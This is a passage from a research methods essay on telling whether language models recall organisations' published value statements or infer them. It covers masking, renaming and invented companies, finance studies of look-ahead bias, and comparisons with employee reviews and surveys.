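Changing the language of the prompt can vary how much the model is likely to have read about an organisation while keeping the organisation the same, which removes some differences between organisations. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Language Blind Spot*, asked three models with web search about 66 European brands in 12 languages. When the prompt asked for leading companies in a market, switching from English to the brand's home language raised the share of answers that named a local brand by 80 percentage points on average. For global and pan-European brands, the rise was 15 points.

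The language had much less effect on how the models described the brands, and the tone became slightly more positive for both groups. This suggests that changing the language might affect a value list less than it affects whether a model mentions the company. The evidence is indirect, because web search was on and Žatuchin assigned the brands to the groups by hand. He also works for Rankfor.AI, whose brand visibility index appears in the paper.

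A study could ask a language model for a Lithuanian company's values in Lithuanian and in English, with search off. If the model recalls the company's published statement, its list should be more specific in the language in which the statement appears more often in the training data. The model's generic default may also differ between languages, so the study would need to make the same comparison for other Lithuanian companies whose statements are equally rare in both languages in the training data.

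Another option is to compare models with different training data. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that Chinese models mention brands more often than international ones because they have read more Chinese text about brands with a strong presence in China. As a hypothesis, this is not evidence about value lists, but it suggests a test with one Chinese and one American company:

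(A_CC − A_CU) − (A_UC − A_UU)

A is the overlap advantage. The first letter is the company's country and the second is the model's, with C for China and U for the United States. The subtraction removes any general advantage of one model and any fixed difference in how distinctive the companies are. A positive result would mean that each model does relatively better with companies from its own country. The test does not isolate recall of the statement, because greater knowledge of local business culture could also produce this result.

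Comparing the old and new versions of one organisation's value statement controls for fame better than comparing different organisations. If a model was trained soon after Boeing revised its values, the training data may contain many copies of the old list and few of the new one. If that model reproduces the old list much more accurately, differences in fame between companies can't explain it. Most of the reporting about Boeing's culture is also the same for both versions, although some of it covers the revision itself, and Boeing may have changed its values because its culture was changing. As with version dating, the scoring would have to use the original phrases.

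## Masking, renaming and inventing organisations

Comparisons between organisations leave room for other explanations, but we have more control over the prompt. We can give a model a short description of an organisation, covering its trade, size, location and history, and ask what the organisation values. We can then change the prompt in one of three ways:

- Masking hides the name and other identifying details, so the model has to work from the rest of the description.
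- Renaming puts another organisation's name on the same description.
- Inventing replaces the real organisation with one that does not exist and so has no published value statement to recall.

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where researchers hide company names so that a model can't use its memory of how the shares later performed. None of these studies generated value lists, but they show how well masking works and how it can mislead.

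### Hiding the name

In an early test, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. They also replaced abbreviations and up to 20 of the company's products and services, because a headline about a new iPhone would still identify Apple.

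To compare the answers, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. Headlines from January 2015 to September 2021 fell within the model's training period, so GPT-3.5 might have remembered what the shares did next. If so, the original headlines should have earned more. The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

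| Headlines | Training period, with name → without | Later period, with name → without |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 25.08 → 30.97 | 16.32 → 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies only | 10.74 → 13.84 | 6.07 → 12.23 |

The masked headlines earned more in the training period, but only the Thomson Reuters difference was significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. The effect was particularly strong for large companies.

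One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown and as good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% after the news, but the deal collapsed six months later, and the "bad news" classification may reflect recall of that collapse.

An organisation's name can change a model's answer in more than one way. "Boeing" may prompt the model to recall the published value statement, but it may also trigger associations from years of news about aircraft safety and change how the model reads the rest of the description. If the list changes when we remove the name, we know that the name made a difference but not why.

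### Disguising the rest of the text

Other details can identify an organisation after its name is removed. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) give the example of an earnings call in which executives of the chip maker AMD discuss results with investors. Without the names of the company and its executives, the opening still mentions a "Financial Analyst Day", 6 May and New York. According to the researchers, many language models can identify AMD from these three details together.

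Their solution is to swap details between companies. They divide each transcript into passages, use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings in other companies' transcripts, and exchange some of the names, dates or places. In the AMD passage, 6 May and New York might become late March and Texas. The altered transcript still reads like an ordinary one, and the swaps made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict company names.

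Greve and Sablica assume that only combinations of such details can identify a text, and they consider the risk from style negligible for their purpose. This is doubtful for descriptions of corporate culture, since "obligation to dissent" contains no name, date or place but points to McKinsey. Swapping also adds false information. Moving a hospital to another city may do little harm, but describing a family firm as a listed company changes what a model can reasonably infer about its values.

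Engelberg and colleagues (2025) rewrite the whole text, a method they call entity neutering. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, one language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until an independent model can't recognise the company. They applied the method to more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. For the articles that the models did not identify, judgements of tone from the original and rewritten texts agreed more than 90% of the time. The two sets of judgements also predicted share returns about equally well. The researchers treat the remaining difference as an upper bound on the effect of remembered information.

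Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, compared two ways of anonymising earnings calls, which averaged about 9,500 tokens and so contained far more clues than a headline. When a program replaced names, numbers, dates and similar details with placeholders such as "ORG_1", GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.88% of the companies. When the researchers used Engelberg and colleagues' procedure, with at most three rounds of masking and paraphrasing, the model identified 9.04%. A more capable model might identify more of the companies from the same anonymised text.

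### Testing whether a model recognises the organisation

In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models could reconstruct masked names and dates from very little context. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* measured how often this happens with recent commercial decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

The test used 400 masked summaries of news about S&P 500 companies from July to September 2025. A program had replaced company names and stock tickers with "the company", people with "an executive" or "a person", and dates with words such as "recently". It deleted share prices and price movements but kept revenue, earnings and company forecasts, because these were the news being summarised. A separate program then checked for leaks and found names, tickers or dates in less than half a percent of the summaries.

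The researchers gave each model a summary and four candidate companies from the same sector and size group. Three of these were wrong answers, chosen because they had a similar amount of news to the right company. This matching was necessary because the right company always had some news. A guess based only on the amount of news would be right 36% of the time with randomly chosen alternatives, but 28% of the time with matched ones. The researchers used the 28% figure as their baseline.

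The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, above the 40% limit that the researchers had set in advance for acceptable masking. Laya, an open-weights model that anyone can download, was right in 32% of cases. With 400 summaries, the margin of error is nearly five percentage points either way, so Laya may have done no better than the baseline.

We can use the baseline to estimate how often a model really recognised the company. Suppose that it recognises a share r of the companies and is right about 28% of the others by luck:

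share correct = r + 0.28 × (1 − r)

This gives an r of about 47% for the weakest commercial model, 64% for the strongest and 6% for Laya. These estimates are rough because a model may recognise a company only partly, for instance by ruling out two candidates without being able to choose between the others.

The paper cautions that recognising a company is not the same as remembering its share returns. The commercial models' readings of the news matched overnight price movements, and the researchers give three reasons to doubt that recognition was responsible:

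- Laya's readings showed a similar but weaker pattern, although it barely recognised the companies.
- Restoring the names hardly helped the model that recognised the most companies. The correlation between its readings and the day's price movements was 0.026 with masked text and 0.029 with the names.
- The commercial models did worse in 2026 than in late 2025, as did the other methods whose earlier results had been clearly positive. Models that remembered the events of 2026 should have had an advantage.

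The researchers acknowledge that none of this directly tests memory. The developers have not disclosed the models' training data, which may include the same news because the models were released after the period in question. The researchers plan another test using news published after the models' release.

The results may also overstate how often models would recognise other organisations, because S&P 500 companies receive a lot of coverage and choosing from four candidates is easier than naming a company unaided.

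### Separating recognised and unrecognised organisations

A model may recognise an organisation from a masked description without recalling its value statement. For example, it might recognise Alaska Airlines from its routes without remembering that the airline's staff should "engage with kindness". Recall is unlikely if the model doesn't recognise the organisation, so a study that masks descriptions should measure recognition and analyse the unrecognised cases separately.

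The model should write the value list first. We then start a new conversation and ask which organisation the description is about, once without candidates and once with four matched ones. Asking for the name first, in the same conversation, would make the model more likely to use it when writing the list.

Suppose a model picks the right organisation for 120 of 200 masked descriptions. Its value lists have an average overlap advantage of 0.18 for those 120 and 0.06 for the other 80, so the overall average is 0.13. A researcher who assumed the masking had worked would attribute the whole 0.13 to inference from attributes, but the average is only 0.06 for the organisations the model failed to pick, where recall is unlikely.

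At a baseline of 28%, about 31 of the 120 correct choices would be correct by chance. Repeating the test with different alternatives would reveal many of these, because a model that is guessing would often change its answer.

The 0.06 may understate what the model can infer, because the organisations it fails to recognise may have vaguer descriptions. To check this, we can compare two similar models on the same description. If only one recognises the organisation but both produce equally specific lists, recognition probably made little difference.

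### Useful information that masking removes

Masking can also make a value list less specific by removing facts that the model needs for inference. Wu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a plan to lay off 10,000 employees, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements would read only that "FIRM_1" will lay off "NUMBER_1" employees.

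To measure this loss, the researchers needed texts about events that the model couldn't remember. They used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's stated training cutoff of October 2023. The model read each transcript and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within 12 months. It repeated the task with masked versions of the transcript, and the researchers compared all the estimates with the actual downgrades. The table shows how much the chance of a downgrade rose, in percentage points, when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher:

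| Version of the transcript | Rise in the chance of a downgrade |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Placeholders for all identifying details | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased | 4.9 |
| Placeholders, but with numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but with companies and people kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but with places kept | 4.9 |

When the researchers used the original and masked estimates together, the masked ones added no detectable information. GPT-4o and o3-mini gave similar results overall. The researchers also tested calls from the year before the cutoff, for which the model might have remembered later downgrades. The estimates predicted downgrades no better for those calls, so memory of the outcomes probably explains little of the difference between original and masked texts.

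Wu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate ten credit-risk factors and quote the passage that best supported each rating. Masking often led it to quote a different passage. Even when it quoted the same passage, it often changed its rating, usually to a more pessimistic one. These changed ratings accounted for about 59% of the loss in predictive power, and changes in the passages accounted for the rest.

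In an earlier abstract, Wu and colleagues made the stronger claim that information loss is "more pervasive and severe" than the effects of lookahead bias when a model judges the tone of earnings calls.

These results make Engelberg and colleagues' upper bound on the effect of memory less reliable. If masking removes useful information, the difference between original and rewritten texts may be much larger than the effect of memory. If the name also distracts the model, as it did in Glasserman and Lin's study, the difference may even be smaller than the effect of memory, because the harm from distraction could offset the benefit of memory.

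For value lists, a fall in specificity after masking therefore usually overstates recall. If masking lowers the overlap advantage from 0.20 to 0.08, some of the 0.12 drop may be due to recall and some to the loss of other facts, such as that the firm has 12 employees or that its founder still runs it. Recall of an outdated statement can have the opposite effect. If the model can recall only Boeing's old values, removing the name might improve its match with the new ones.

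We can estimate the loss by masking descriptions of organisations that published their first value statement after the model's training cutoff. The model can't recall these statements, so any fall in its overlap advantage must have another cause. If the fall is 0.05, about 0.07 of the original 0.12 can be attributed to recall. This assumes that masking removes equally useful details from both groups, and that the model has about as much information about the organisations in each group.

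The credit study is only a partial guide to value lists. GPT-4o-mini could not have remembered the downgrades, but it may have known a lot about the companies from before the cutoff. That knowledge helps predict a downgrade, but in a study of value lists it is part of what masking is meant to exclude. The improvement from keeping numbers is clearer evidence that masking them loses information, although precise figures can also identify a company. A good compromise is to round the figures, replacing "4,870 employees" with "about 5,000 employees" instead of a placeholder.

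Masking has little effect when the text already contains the answer. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, Kim and Lim (2026) had a model score 41,640 analyst reports on ten questions, such as whether the analyst expected earnings to grow. They then used the scores to tell reports that raised a share-price target from reports that lowered it. Accuracy was 0.860 with the original text and 0.859 with the company's name and the target price hidden, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The analysts had written their opinions into the reports, so the model hardly needed the company's name. Similarly, a description of how people at a firm treat one another may be nearly as informative without the firm's name.

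### Crossing names and descriptions

We use a crossed design that takes two organisations at a time and puts each one's name on its own description and on the other's. Every named prompt contains a full description, so we can measure the effect of the name without removing useful details. We also give the model each description with no name, which makes six prompts per pair.

A value that appears with the same name under different descriptions probably comes from stored knowledge, while the model has probably inferred a value that appears with the same description under different names. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes how names can lead models to rely on stored knowledge and give answers that the text does not support. No published study appears to have used the crossed design for value lists.

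Suppose that A and B are British delivery firms of similar size. A publishes the values integrity, safety, candour and thrift. Its description says that it carries hazardous chemicals and runs a school for drivers. B publishes integrity, sustainability, curiosity and patience. Its description says that it belongs to its employees and delivers parcels by electric van. Neither description mentions the published values. A model might write these invented lists:

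| Name in the prompt | With A's description | With B's description |
|---|---|---|
| A | Integrity, safety, learning, candour | Integrity, sustainability, shared ownership, candour |
| B | Integrity, safety, learning, curiosity | Integrity, sustainability, shared ownership, curiosity |
| None | Integrity, safety, learning, teamwork | Integrity, sustainability, shared ownership, teamwork |

Candour appears whenever the prompt names A, even with B's description, and curiosity appears whenever it names B. Neither description suggests these values, so the model probably associates them with the names. Safety and learning appear whenever the prompt includes A's description, and sustainability and shared ownership appear whenever it includes B's. Integrity appears in all six lists, so the model probably lists it by default. Teamwork appears only when the prompt gives no name, perhaps to fill the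 fourth place.

We can measure the two effects by comparing each list with both published statements:

M = overlap with A's statement − overlap with B's statement

M is positive when a list fits A better and negative when it fits B better. With the Jaccard index, M is 0.46 when the prompt has A's name and description, −0.46 when it has B's, and 0 for the two mixed prompts. The effects are:

Name effect = average M with A's name − average M with B's name

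Description effect = average M with A's description − average M with B's description

Across the four named prompts, the name and the description each have an effect of 0.46 on M. A researcher who tested only prompts whose names and descriptions matched would find a difference of 0.91 in M and might attribute all of it to recall, although half came from the descriptions.

The lists generated from unnamed descriptions help us check whether the model recognised the firm. If candour had appeared in the list for A's unnamed description, the model might well have recognised A and recalled the value. We should still run the recognition test, because a model can recognise a firm without using any values it remembers.

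A value that follows the name does not have to come from the published statement. The model may have read about candour at A in the news, or guessed it from a name such as "Plain Dealing Freight". Checking the lists for unusual phrases from the statement would also help to distinguish these cases.

If a mixed prompt combines Disney's name with a description of an aircraft manufacturer, the model may comment on the mismatch or ignore either the name or the description. Pairing organisations from the same sector, with similar sizes and locations, reduces this risk.

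Models also differ in how much they rely on the text in the prompt. When Havaldar and Santus inserted a company's name into another company's paragraph, Claude Sonnet 4 changed more of its correct answers than GPT-5 did. If the name has little effect, the model may therefore be relying heavily on the description, even if it has memorised the published values. Asking for the values with only the name can reveal that memorisation.

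The wording of the request also matters, because "Based on this description, what does the firm value?" directs the model to the description, while "What are A's official values?" directs it to the name. A study should test both wordings. It would also need many pairs and several lists for each prompt.

### Inventing an organisation

An invented organisation has no published value statement, news coverage or employee reviews for the model to recall. If the model gives it a distinctive list of values, that list must come from the description, associations with the name, the generic default or invention.

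We can invent a twin for a real organisation, A. Like A, the twin might carry hazardous chemicals and train its own drivers, but it would have a different name and history. We then compare the model's list for the twin with A's published statement. If the twin's list matches the statement almost as well as A's list does, the model could have produced most of A's match without recalling A.

Invented organisations also show how readily a model makes up an answer. If we check that no "Harbour Light Credit Union" exists and then ask a model for its official values, the correct answer is "unknown". If the model confidently lists five values, its confidence about real credit unions is poor evidence that it recalls their values.

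#### When the name resembles a real one

A model may confuse an invented organisation with a real one that has a similar name. The closest evidence is indirect. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Nike. Each question was about a property that fitted only one meaning, such as a founding year for a company or a colour for a fruit. The models had already shown knowledge of both meanings, but their answers used the right one in only 85% of cases on average.

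The errors tended to favour the more popular meaning. When the researchers asked for the gender of Amazon, meaning the figure from Greek myth, Mixtral replied that Amazon was a company. Stating the intended meaning raised the models' accuracy from 80.0% to 90.5%. Even when the researchers asked about "a person Boeing", though, Mixtral answered that Boeing was a multinational corporation.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the names matched the famous companies exactly. Still, the results suggest that a model might give an invented law firm called "Patagonia Legal" environmental values because of the clothing company, even if the prompt says the two are unrelated.

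Before using an invented name, researchers should search for real organisations with similar names and ask the model what it knows about each. They can also run each description under several names and check that the lists stay similar. Glasserman and Lin replaced their placeholder with other random strings and got similar results. Meaningless strings don't resemble a real firm's name, but they may make it obvious that the organisation is not real.

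#### When the description copies a real one

An invented online shoe retailer famous for its customer service closely resembles Zappos. If the model then lists "deliver WOW through service", it may have recalled the value from Zappos. The risk is greater when a language model writes the description, since it may reuse details of companies from its training data. Invented twins are especially vulnerable, because the model is more likely to recognise the original when the twin closely resembles it.

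We can adapt the recognition test to detect this by showing the model the invented description with four real organisations from the same sector and asking which one it describes. There is no correct answer, so the choices should vary when we change the order and wording. If the model picks the same organisation in 60% of trials, we should rewrite the description. We should also ask without listing candidates, in case the description resembles an organisation outside the four.

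#### When the model treats the task as fiction

If a prompt begins "Imagine a company called...", the model may treat the list as creative writing and produce more colourful or idealistic values than it would for a real firm. The list would then be a poor guide to what the model infers about real organisations.

Calling an organisation fictional may not stop the model from drawing on its training data about real names, either. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, described in the LessWrong post *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, the researcher placed Mary Mallon, the real woman known as Typhoid Mary, in a fictional disease outbreak. When the model recognised her name, it weighed the evidence in the story differently, partly in line with her real history. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one small model and one person, and the site marked the post as being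 of insufficient quality. But it is a good reason to keep real founders, executives and competitors out of an invented description.

Prompts for real and invented organisations should have the same format and length, and neither should contain a word such as "imagine". We can then repeat the test with an added sentence calling every organisation fictional, including the real ones with their names hidden. If that sentence makes the lists for real organisations more colourful, it probably does the same to the lists for invented ones.

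## What remains once recall is controlled, and whether employees confirm it

Masking a description or leaving out the organisation's name usually makes a value list less specific. We can compare several prompts to estimate how much of the specificity could come from recall and how much must come from another source. The part that recall can't explain may still be wrong about the organisation, so we also need to compare it with what employees say.

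### Dividing up a matching score

Suppose a judge has to match generated lists to ten organisations from several sectors. A study might produce these invented figures:

| What the model knows from the prompt | Lists matched correctly | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge guesses) | 10% | |
| Sector only | 25% | 15 points |
| Masked description | 30% | 5 points |
| Description with the name | 70% | 40 points |

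With the name, the judge does 60 points better than chance. The sector accounts for 15 of those points, the rest of the description for 5 and the name for 40. The sector's 15 points would disappear if all ten organisations belonged to the same sector.

The description's 5-point difference, between 25% and 30%, could easily be due to chance. With 200 lists for each prompt, the margin of error for this difference is almost nine points either way. A study would need about 1,250 independent lists for each prompt, from many more than ten organisations, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

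The 40 points are an upper bound on what the name adds through recall of the published value statement, because the model may also associate the name with news reports, court records and employees' reviews, any of which could make its list easier to match. The bound also assumes that the name doesn't distract the model. Glasserman and Lin found that company names in news headlines can do this. Distraction would lower the 70% and hide some of the recall.

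As with masking, organisations that published their first value statement after the training cutoff can help narrow the range. If the name raises their score from 30% to 42%, other knowledge explains about 12 of the 40 points, which leaves about 28 for recall.

The 30% for masked descriptions may contain recall too, because a model can sometimes recognise an organisation without its name. Suppose it recognises one organisation in nine and does as well on those as it does with the name. On the others, it does only as well as it does with the sector:

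1/9 × 70% + 8/9 × 25% = 30%

In that case, the unrecognised descriptions added nothing beyond the sector, and recall could explain all 5 points. Residual specificity would be only 15 points if recall explained everything beyond the sector, and 32 points if masking worked and the 28-point estimate for recall was correct.

### Other knowledge may not come from employees

A model's list of a company's values may draw on more than the company's published statement and still not reflect what employees value. Li, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, used ChatGPT to extract comments on company culture from 2.4 million reports by stock market analysts, 243,000 earnings calls and 5.3 million employee reviews. Analysts and managers considered innovation, collaboration and performance the most important parts of culture, while employees put collaboration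 and a focus on people first. Analysts and managers attributed changes in culture mainly to business strategy, while employees attributed them mainly to the management team.

A model that has read mostly business news about a company might list innovation when the company's employees would put teamwork first. Even if the list were specific to that company and not recalled from its website, it could still misrepresent the employees. The risk may be greater for small firms, since Li and colleagues found that insiders' and outsiders' views of culture differed less at large ones.

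### Published values and employee reviews

Recall would do little harm if employees' accounts closely matched the published statements, because a recalled list would also describe the values held. To test whether the two match, researchers for MIT Sloan Management Review compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with over 1.2 million anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor.

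The researchers assumed that a company with a shorter list puts more emphasis on each value, so they gave each value a weight of one divided by the number of values on the list. Innovation had a weight of 25% at the broker Charles Schwab, which listed four values, but 5% at the mortgage lender Quicken Loans, which listed 19. Values that a company did not list had a weight of zero. The researchers then ranked the companies by these weights within each of 33 industries, so a bank was compared only with other financial firms.

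The data on employees' views came from the 2019 Culture 500, an index that ranks companies on nine common values. Each company had a sentiment score for each value, based on how positively employees wrote about that value. If half of the employees who discussed integrity did so positively, the company scored 50% for integrity.

Companies that emphasised a value were not reliably rated better on it by their employees. All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. The study did not involve generated lists, but the result suggests that a model could recall every statement perfectly and still provide almost no information about how employees rate a company against its competitors.

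The sentiment score measures how positively employees speak of a value, not how strongly they hold it. Reviewers at a company where everyone cares about integrity may complain about small lapses and lower its score, while a few friendly remarks may produce a high score at a company where hardly anyone thinks about it. The lack of correlation is therefore good evidence that companies don't reliably live up to their published values in their employees' view, but weaker evidence about which values employees consider important.

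The weights are also rough. Netflix acknowledges that integrity, respect and collaboration matter, but its statement emphasises five other values that set the company apart. Counting only those five would give integrity a weight of zero, even though Netflix may take it for granted.

Employee reviews have their own biases, and the results may depend on the website. *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews* (2025) found that ratings averaged 0.47 points higher on Glassdoor than on Blind, a workplace forum that verifies its users' employers, and that the odds of a high rating were about twice as great. Glassdoor (2019) points out that companies cannot remove critical reviews, and that review text is more informative about a culture than star ratings are.

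The criticisms differed too. On Glassdoor, 58.9% of negative comments concerned a "market" culture, meaning one focused on competition and results, compared with 36.1% on Blind. About two-thirds of positive comments on both sites referred to a supportive, collaborative culture. A generated list that emphasised results might therefore seem to fit employees' complaints better on Glassdoor than on Blind. Verification is not the only possible explanation for the difference, because the two sites may also attract different people.

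### Published values and employee surveys

Surveys reach employees who would never write a review. In their 2011 draft, Guiso and colleagues used data from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that sends a 58-question survey to random samples of a company's employees. About 60% responded. The researchers sorted the questions into the nine categories they had used for company websites. For example, "This is a physically safe place to work" counted towards safety.

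The researchers matched 197 S&P 500 companies with survey data. Whether a company advertised a value on its website did not correlate with how highly employees scored the company on that value. If companies had passed their values on to managers but not to other staff, managers' answers should have matched the websites more closely, but they showed the same lack of correlation.

However, the survey had a problem with discriminant validity. Scores for the nine values correlated between 0.83 and 0.96 with employees' overall opinion of the company as a place to work, and the researchers concluded that they had, in effect, only one variable. People who like their employer may agree with every favourable statement about it. If so, the survey can identify companies with contented staff but can't easily show that staff at one company put safety before teamwork. Even a generated list that correctly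 identified a company's leading value might not correlate with these scores.

The companies were also quite similar. They had applied to take part, and their integrity scores averaged 4.09 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. So little variation makes any correlation harder to find.

Guiso and colleagues doubted that the website data were just noise, because companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation. They suggested that companies may choose their advertised values for an outside audience. For instance, a company whose staff prize cooperation might leave it off the website because customers don't care about it. If so, a model that repeats the website describes how the company wants outsiders to see it.

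### Integrity on the website and integrity at work

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales compared company performance with both the values companies advertise and the values their employees perceive. Advertised integrity had no detectable relationship with profitability, stock market valuation or the number of class action lawsuits. Companies that advertised it did have more satisfied customers, perhaps because the advertising is partly aimed at customers.

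Employees' perception of management's integrity was related to company performance. The researchers measured this perception with two survey statements, "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". When agreement with the first was one standard deviation higher, Tobin's q, a measure of a company's market value relative to its assets, was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

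The two statements correlated 0.91 with each other, so the researchers worried about a halo effect, in which a general opinion of the company colours every answer. To reduce it, they controlled for agreement with a statement that had little to do with integrity. The 0.19 figure comes from controlling for whether employees considered the workplace physically safe. When they controlled for "I can be myself around here" instead, the figure was 0.47. The relationship with profitability was statistically significant only with the second control.

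The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than their size, and the researchers do not claim that integrity causes better performance. The published version, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), keeps the conclusion that employees' perceptions appear relevant to performance but proclaimed values do not.

"Integrity" in a generated list could refer to a value the company states on its website or to the trustworthy management associated with better performance. If the model took the word from the website, we should not assume that the company has such management.

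### Making employees choose between values

A questionnaire can limit the halo effect by making people choose between values. In the Organizational Culture Profile, which Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell introduced in 1991, members sort 54 short value statements into nine groups, from the most to the least characteristic of their organisation. Each group has a fixed size, so an employee who loves the company can't put every statement in the top group.

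Averaging the employees' answers gives a ranking for the organisation. A model could sort the same 54 statements, and we could check whether its ranking fits the answers of that organisation's employees better than those of employees elsewhere. We should also randomly split the employees into two groups and compare the groups' rankings. If the groups barely agree, the organisation may have no shared ranking for a model to find.

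*Adaptability Voice and Psychological Contract Breach*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, adapts the Profile for written texts. It compares the values in consultancy firms' annual reports with the experiences employees describe on Glassdoor, using ChatGPT to help code both. Using reviews is cheaper than running a survey, but they cover only what reviewers chose to mention. Because the researcher supplied the texts to ChatGPT, the dissertation does not test what a model can recall about the firms.

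Employees can repeat the published statement too. They may have seen it on posters or learned it in staff training, and a question such as "What are our values?" can lead them to recite it. A generated list could then match the survey results because both repeat the published statement. Asking employees what people are praised for, or what they do when two goals conflict, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

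### Holding the published statement constant

Partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree after removing what each shares with a third. Suppose that we have three measures of one value, such as innovation, for many organisations:

- G is how often the value appears in the generated lists.
- P is the weight of the value in the published statement.
- E is the importance of the value in employees' reports.

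Writing r(GE) for the correlation between G and E, and so on, the partial correlation is:

r(GE, holding P constant) = [r(GE) − r(GP) × r(PE)] / √{[1 − r(GP)²] × [1 − r(PE)²]}

Suppose the correlations are 0.30 between the lists and employees' reports, 0.80 between the lists and the statements, and 0.25 between the statements and employees' reports. These figures are invented. The result is:

(0.30 − 0.80 × 0.25) / √(0.36 × 0.9375) = 0.10 / 0.58 ≈ 0.17

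If the lists were related to employees' reports only through the published statements, we would expect a correlation of 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.20. The correlation is 0.30, so the lists contain a little more information about the reports than the statements do alone. The statements explain about 6% of the variation in employees' reports, and the statements and lists together explain about 9%.

A study would need about 260 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.17 at the 5% significance level. With the 197 companies in Guiso and colleagues' comparison, the chance of detecting it would be about two in three.

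Mistakes in coding the published statements can make the partial correlation too high, because the adjustment then removes only some of the recall. If coding errors caused 30% of the variation in P, correcting for them would reduce the partial correlation from 0.17 to about 0.05. It can also be too high if the model recalls an old statement and we adjust only for the current one. Recall of the old version would then look like independent knowledge, so a study should include every version that was online before the training cutoff.

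The analysis also needs to control for sector and company reputation. A model may attribute attractive values to admired companies, and satisfied employees may give similar answers.

The adjustment can also remove too much. For example, a model may have learned from accident reports and miners' accounts that the staff of a mining company take safety seriously. If the company also publishes safety as a value, the adjustment attributes the overlap to the published statement, even though the model had independent evidence.

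If published values were uncorrelated with employees' reports, recall alone could not make the generated lists match those reports. A correlation between the lists and the reports that was too large to be due to chance would then be evidence of other knowledge, even without controlling for published values. The employee comparisons by MIT Sloan Management Review and by Guiso and colleagues suggest that published values may be nearly uncorrelated with employees' reports, at least for the values and measures they used.

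### Language models and employees' answers

No published study appears to have compared generated value lists for named organisations with unpublished employee surveys, which a model could not have read in training. In the closest recent work, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents to a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer its 68 questions as those people. The questions covered work performance, engagement and attitudes to change.

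The researchers combined several comparisons, such as the spread of the answers and the correlations between questions, into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical procedure that used only other respondents' answers, with no language model, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people whom the models were imitating scored 0.89. The models' answers also varied too little, and they produced statistically significant relationships on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

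Recall of the questionnaire does not seem to explain the scores, because models could repeat at most 4.7% of the questions word for word, and how much they could repeat was unrelated to similarity. The models did better with differences between groups. Changing a profile's job role shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other staff.

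In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 models that write their answers and 14 decision models, which return probabilities instead. They compared successive releases in ten product lines. The latest release was reliably worse than an earlier one in five lines and reliably better in none.

They then tested how well the decision models predicted each person's own answers. Every model did worse than a forecast that ignored the person and used how often other respondents chose each answer. A statistical model that used the eleven profile details, including sector and organisation size, improved on that forecast by only 1.0%. The profiles contained very little information about individual answers, so a better language model might not have helped much.

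These results give only indirect reason for caution about inference from attributes. The survey asked employees about their own work and attitudes, not their employer's values, and the profiles did not name the employer. Sector and size could help to predict an organisation's average even if they predict one person's answers poorly.

Studies of value lists should include a similar baseline. Before crediting a model with knowledge of an organisation, we can check whether its list predicts the employees' ranking better than the average ranking from other organisations does.

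Models may come closer to survey results on subjects that many people write about. *A technological construction of society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2025) found that GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of 580 occupations correlated highly with those from a British survey. A model can learn how people regard doctors from the many texts that discuss them, but far fewer texts describe what the staff of one logistics firm value.

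### When the published statement is the right target

Someone building a compliance tool could object that employees' accounts are irrelevant. A company that publishes integrity as a value wants its chatbot to be honest even if some of its salespeople are not. For this purpose, the official statement is the standard, so a model that recalls it accurately has given the right answer.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, three-quarters of the corporate value statements it studied have an introduction explaining the role of culture, which is mainly to guide employees' actions and decisions. Guiso and colleagues explain that a company might need such a guide because it can't write a contract or a rule for every situation. Making customer service a value, for example, tells employees not to sacrifice service for a quick profit. If employees then report poor service, that means they have fallen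 short of the standard, not that the standard has changed.

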